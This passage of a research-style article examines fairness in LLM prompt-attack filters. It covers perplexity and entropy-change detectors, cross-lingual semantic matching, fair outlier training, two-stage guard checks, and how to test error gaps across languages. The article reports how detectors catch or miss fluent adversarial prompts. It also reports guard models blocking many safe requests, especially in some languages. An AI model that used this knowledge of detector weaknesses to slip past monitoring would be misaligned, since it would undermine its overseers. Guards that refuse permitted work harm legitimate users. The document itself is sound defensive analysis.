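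### Which kinds of equality can hold together

An operator usually can't make a filter equal in every respect. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that an operator can equalise both the false positive rate and the detection rate across groups without retraining the classifier. The operator sets a threshold for each group and, where necessary, chooses between thresholds at random. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) describes a tool of this kind for a model that predicts which patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction.

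Equalising both the false positive rate and the detection rate can mean making the filter worse for the group it serves best. In the example above, an operator could set the threshold at 3.33 for everyone and then flag about 1% of the majority's prompts at random. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of about 1% and a detection rate of about 37%, but the random flags would not help the smaller group.

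Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, considered a third kind of equality, in which a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group. If attacks are more common in one group, an imperfect filter can't achieve this along with equal false positive and detection rates. Suppose a filter flags 1% of harmless prompts and catches half of attacks in both groups. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack in one group and 1 in 10,000 in the other, about 4.8% of flags are correct in the first group and 0.5% in the second. To reach 4.8% in the second group while still catching half of attacks, the filter would have to flag only 0.1% of that group's harmless prompts.

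Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* for scores meant to express a probability, such as a 20% chance that a prompt is an attack. If the groups have different shares of attacks and the predictions are imperfect, such a score can't meet three conditions at once: it is accurate in every group, harmless prompts have the same average score in every group, and attacks have the same average score in every group.

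The second result matters only if an operator converts perplexity scores into probabilities of attack. Chouldechova's result matters when people treat flags as evidence, for example when a reviewer reads them or an operator suspends accounts that collect too many. When the filter refuses requests automatically, the false positive rate is the better measure of what harmless users experience, so it seems the most important one to equalise.

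No one has published reliable attack rates by language or dialect, so it is unknown whether they differ between groups. Even if they don't, a scoring model that is worse at telling attacks from harmless text in one group will produce unequal rates of false positives, missed attacks, or both, unless the operator makes the filter worse for the other group. Improving the model's scoring for the first group avoids this trade-off.

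### Scoring text with a model of its own language

An operator could score Hindi with a model that predicts Hindi well. This could lower the scores of harmless prompts without lowering those of gibberish, which a lenient threshold can't do. If a better model reduced the smaller group's shift from one standard deviation to a quarter of one, the group's false positive rate at the original threshold of 2.33 would fall from 9.2% to 1.9%. The filter would still catch 75% of attacks in both styles.

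A filter might wrongly flag fewer prompts if it scored each one with a model that is good at the prompt's language, but nobody appears to have published a test of this for a safety filter. The operator would have to identify the language, unless the filter scored each prompt with several models and used the lowest anomaly score. Gibberish should score high on every model, while ordinary Hindi should score high only on models that are poor at Hindi. But each additional model gives an attacker another chance to find a string that one model predicts well, and some dialects may have too little text to train a good model.

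### Looking for a change within the prompt

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting rise in entropy, the measure of a model's uncertainty that Yang used, instead of a high average perplexity. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It measures entropy at each token of the developer's system prompt and calculates the median and the typical spread.
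2. It measures entropy at each token of the user's message and expresses the result as a number of spreads above or below that median.
3. It adds these numbers to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total would become negative.
4. It flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

Values of 0.4, −0.9, 0.2 and −0.3 produce running totals of 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0, so brief surprises don't accumulate. Twelve tokens in a row with a value of 1 produce a total of 12.

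The main test used harmless prompts with about the same perplexity as fluent attacks, so overall perplexity could not separate the two. The comparison used F1 score, which weights the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct equally. The entropy detector scored between 0.77 and 0.85 on six models, while the best version of windowed perplexity for each model scored between 0.74 and 0.83.

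A second test on Llama 2 is more relevant to people whose writing scores high on perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts, some in languages other than English, with one, two or three times the perplexity of fluent attacks.

| Perplexity of harmless prompts relative to attacks | Entropy change: false positives | Entropy change: attacks caught | Windowed perplexity: false positives | Windowed perplexity: attacks caught |
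|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | 29% | 84% | 37% | 82% |
| Twice as high | 20% | 83% | 49% | 80% |
| Three times as high | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |

The entropy detector wrongly flagged much less of the harmless text with high perplexity, but even its false positive rate of 18% is far more than most operators would accept. The 99% rate exaggerates the difference between the detectors, because the researchers chose a new threshold for each row to maximise F1, and a detector that separates the two classes poorly can get its best F1 by flagging almost everything. Choosing new thresholds also means the test doesn't show what would happen if users' prompts changed after an operator had set one.

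The researchers left Swahili and Finnish out of this test to avoid "extreme tokenization artifacts". Speakers of such languages may be the people most at risk, though the exclusion is understandable in a controlled experiment. The researchers also don't report false positive rates by language. The detector lost its advantage over windowed perplexity when they tested it on a family of attacks they hadn't used to set the threshold.

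The detector could wrongly flag dialect speakers because it compares a message with the system prompt rather than with the beginning of the same message. Yang found that entropy tends to be higher for African American English. If a user's whole message has somewhat higher entropy than the system prompt, the detector's running total could keep growing until the message is flagged, especially if it is long. Taking the baseline from the start of the user's own message might prevent this, but the detector would then miss a prompt that is an attack from the first word. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false positive rates across languages and not using the detector alone.

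### Matching meaning across languages

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that compares prompts by meaning. It uses a collection of 13,811 harmful English prompts, each converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings, even in different languages. The filter converts each new prompt in the same way and flags it if it is close enough to any prompt in the collection. It therefore flags prompts for resembling known attacks rather than for being unusual. Unusual spelling or grammar might matter less as a result, although the study did not test dialects, romanised text or mixed languages.

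The filter catches more attacks when they closely follow familiar templates. At a false positive rate of at most 1%, it caught 92% of templated attacks in English and 79% to 88% of their translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. In a more varied collection of harmful requests, it caught only 3% in English and 5% to 6% in translation.

In a test with a looser threshold, the usual inequality reversed, with the filter flagging 80% of harmless English prompts and 29% to 55% of their translations. It also caught 98% of attacks in English but only 70% to 91% in the other languages. This is probably because the reference prompts are all in English, so other English prompts tend to be closer to them. Adding harmful prompts in other languages to the reference set might correct this, but Alanova and colleagues found that larger sets produced more false positives.

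### Training for more equal treatment

Shekhar and colleagues trained their outlier detector, FairOD, to treat groups more equally. Training minimises three things together:

- the error in rebuilding each record, as in an ordinary detector
- the correlation between people's outlier scores and their group
- departures from the order in which an ordinary detector ranks people within each group

The last part is necessary because a detector could otherwise equalise flag rates by flagging people at random. FairOD uses group membership only during training, so an operator would not have to guess anyone's dialect when using it. The researchers report that it detected outliers about as well as an ordinary detector, and sometimes better.

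FairOD equalises the share of people flagged in each group, which differs only slightly from the false positive rate when attacks are rare. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90% flags 1.09% of all prompts.

FairOD does not guarantee equal detection. Its training data has no labels for real outliers, so the method assumes that the ordinary detector ranks people correctly within each group. That assumption is doubtful for a perplexity filter, which might rank the heaviest dialect users highest among dialect speakers, leaving them with most of the group's false positives. Shekhar and colleagues also warn that equalising scores separately by race and by age may leave scores unequal for combinations of the two, such as older Black people.

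Developers of harm classifiers can instead change the training examples. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware balanced harmful and harmless examples by language and by form, putting the same role-play framings, code blocks and encodings around both so that form would not predict the label. Balanced examples don't guarantee equal results, since the finished guard apparently still did badly on harmless Hindi prompts.

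### A second check instead of a refusal

An operator can also reduce the harm a flag causes. If an unusual score only triggers a check by a guard model, a harmless user may never notice the check.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested an entropy detector that sends flagged prompts to a second filter, the first version of Llama Guard, instead of refusing them. They used 724 attacks and 16,573 harmless prompts, most of which had high perplexity by design. The detector sent 9,996 prompts to Llama Guard and allowed the rest. At least 9,272 of the flagged prompts were harmless, so refusing every flagged prompt would have blocked more than half of all harmless prompts. The published results imply that Llama Guard blocked only about 140 of the harmless prompts it received.

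This comparison overstates the benefit of the second check, because an operator who refused prompts directly would choose a much higher threshold. Comparing the two-stage system with Llama Guard alone is more informative. Llama Guard alone blocked about 180 harmless prompts and caught 85% of attacks. The two-stage system blocked fewer harmless prompts and saved computing by running 42% fewer guard checks, but it caught slightly fewer attacks (82%).

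A guard that rechecks flagged prompts can reduce the gap between groups without making the first filter fairer. Suppose the filter flags 1% of the majority's harmless prompts and 9.2% of a smaller group's, and the guard wrongly confirms 1 in 20 of those flags. The final false positive rates are 0.05% and 0.46%. The ratio between them hasn't changed, but the smaller group now gets about 5 refusals per 1,000 harmless prompts instead of 92. If the guard is less accurate in the smaller group's language and wrongly confirms a third of that group's flags, the group gets about 31 refusals.

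The choice of guard affects how many safe actions are blocked and how much that number varies by language. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests, Nemotron 3.5, with 30 billion parameters, blocked 34% of safe actions when the request was in English. Translating the request into German or Amharic added about 5 percentage points. ShieldAgent blocked fewer safe actions in all five other languages than in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked about 1% of safe actions, and its error rates did not change in any language.

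Gemini's verdicts were also the same when the researchers hid the user's request from it, apparently because the agent's earlier steps contained enough information. Hiding the request would stop its language from affecting a guard's decision, but the guard then couldn't use the request to tell whether the user wanted an unusual action.

### Notices and appeals

Telling users that an unusual piece of text caused the refusal would let them rephrase it, or describe an error message instead of pasting it. Some filters could also point to the lines responsible. The entropy detector's alarms could be precise enough for this, because in the main Llama 2 test it never raised one on an attack prompt before the attack string began. No published study seems to have tested such notices for an anomaly-based filter.

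An appeal helps most when the operator counts flags against an account or sends messages to human reviewers. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. If a service flags 1% of 10 million harmless prompts a day and users appeal 5% of those flags, it receives 5,000 appeals a day, which is work for five to seven people at the pace of social media moderators. Finding reviewers for every language would be harder than paying for their time, and a decision the next day is too late for someone who needs a quick answer from a chatbot.

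### Measuring whether a remedy worked

Sabadin and colleagues recommend reporting the false positive rate and the share of harmful messages missed for every language and dialect, along with the number of test cases behind each figure. They consider a fix for one community's false positives unfinished until someone has measured how it affects that community's protection.

They also warn against reading too much into the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Suppose a filter wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless prompts in each of ten groups, and a tester tries 100 prompts per group. By chance, it might flag 6 in one group and 15 in another. On average, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would be 9.2 percentage points, even though the filter treats everyone equally. The expected gap grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of cases:

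| Cases per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

A tester can check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the results among the groups thousands of times and recording the gap each time. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, the keyword list's false positive rates differed by 52.7 percentage points between the best and worst languages, compared with 8.5 expected by chance. Without romanised Hindi, the gap for the small Qwen3Guard was 9.9 points, less than the 11.6 expected by chance.

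By one calculation, a test needs about 200 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's error rate is 20% when the others' is 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 per group. The test needs that many harmless messages and that many harmful ones in every language.

These numbers assume that the cases are independent. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's 1,220 test steps came from only 58 user instructions. One instruction, a question about hotels in Paris, had 26 steps. A guard blocked 12% of them in the original language and 92% after the instruction was translated into Turkish. Those steps are closer to one case than to 26. Similarly, 1,000 prompts from ten dialect speakers provide much less information about the dialect than 1,000 prompts from 500 speakers.

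Filters with low false positive rates need larger tests. If a filter flags 2 of 200 harmless prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%, so 200 prompts are too few to tell whether the filter flags a group at the same rate as everyone else or three times as often. If it flags 20 of 2,000, the range narrows to about 0.6% to 1.5%.
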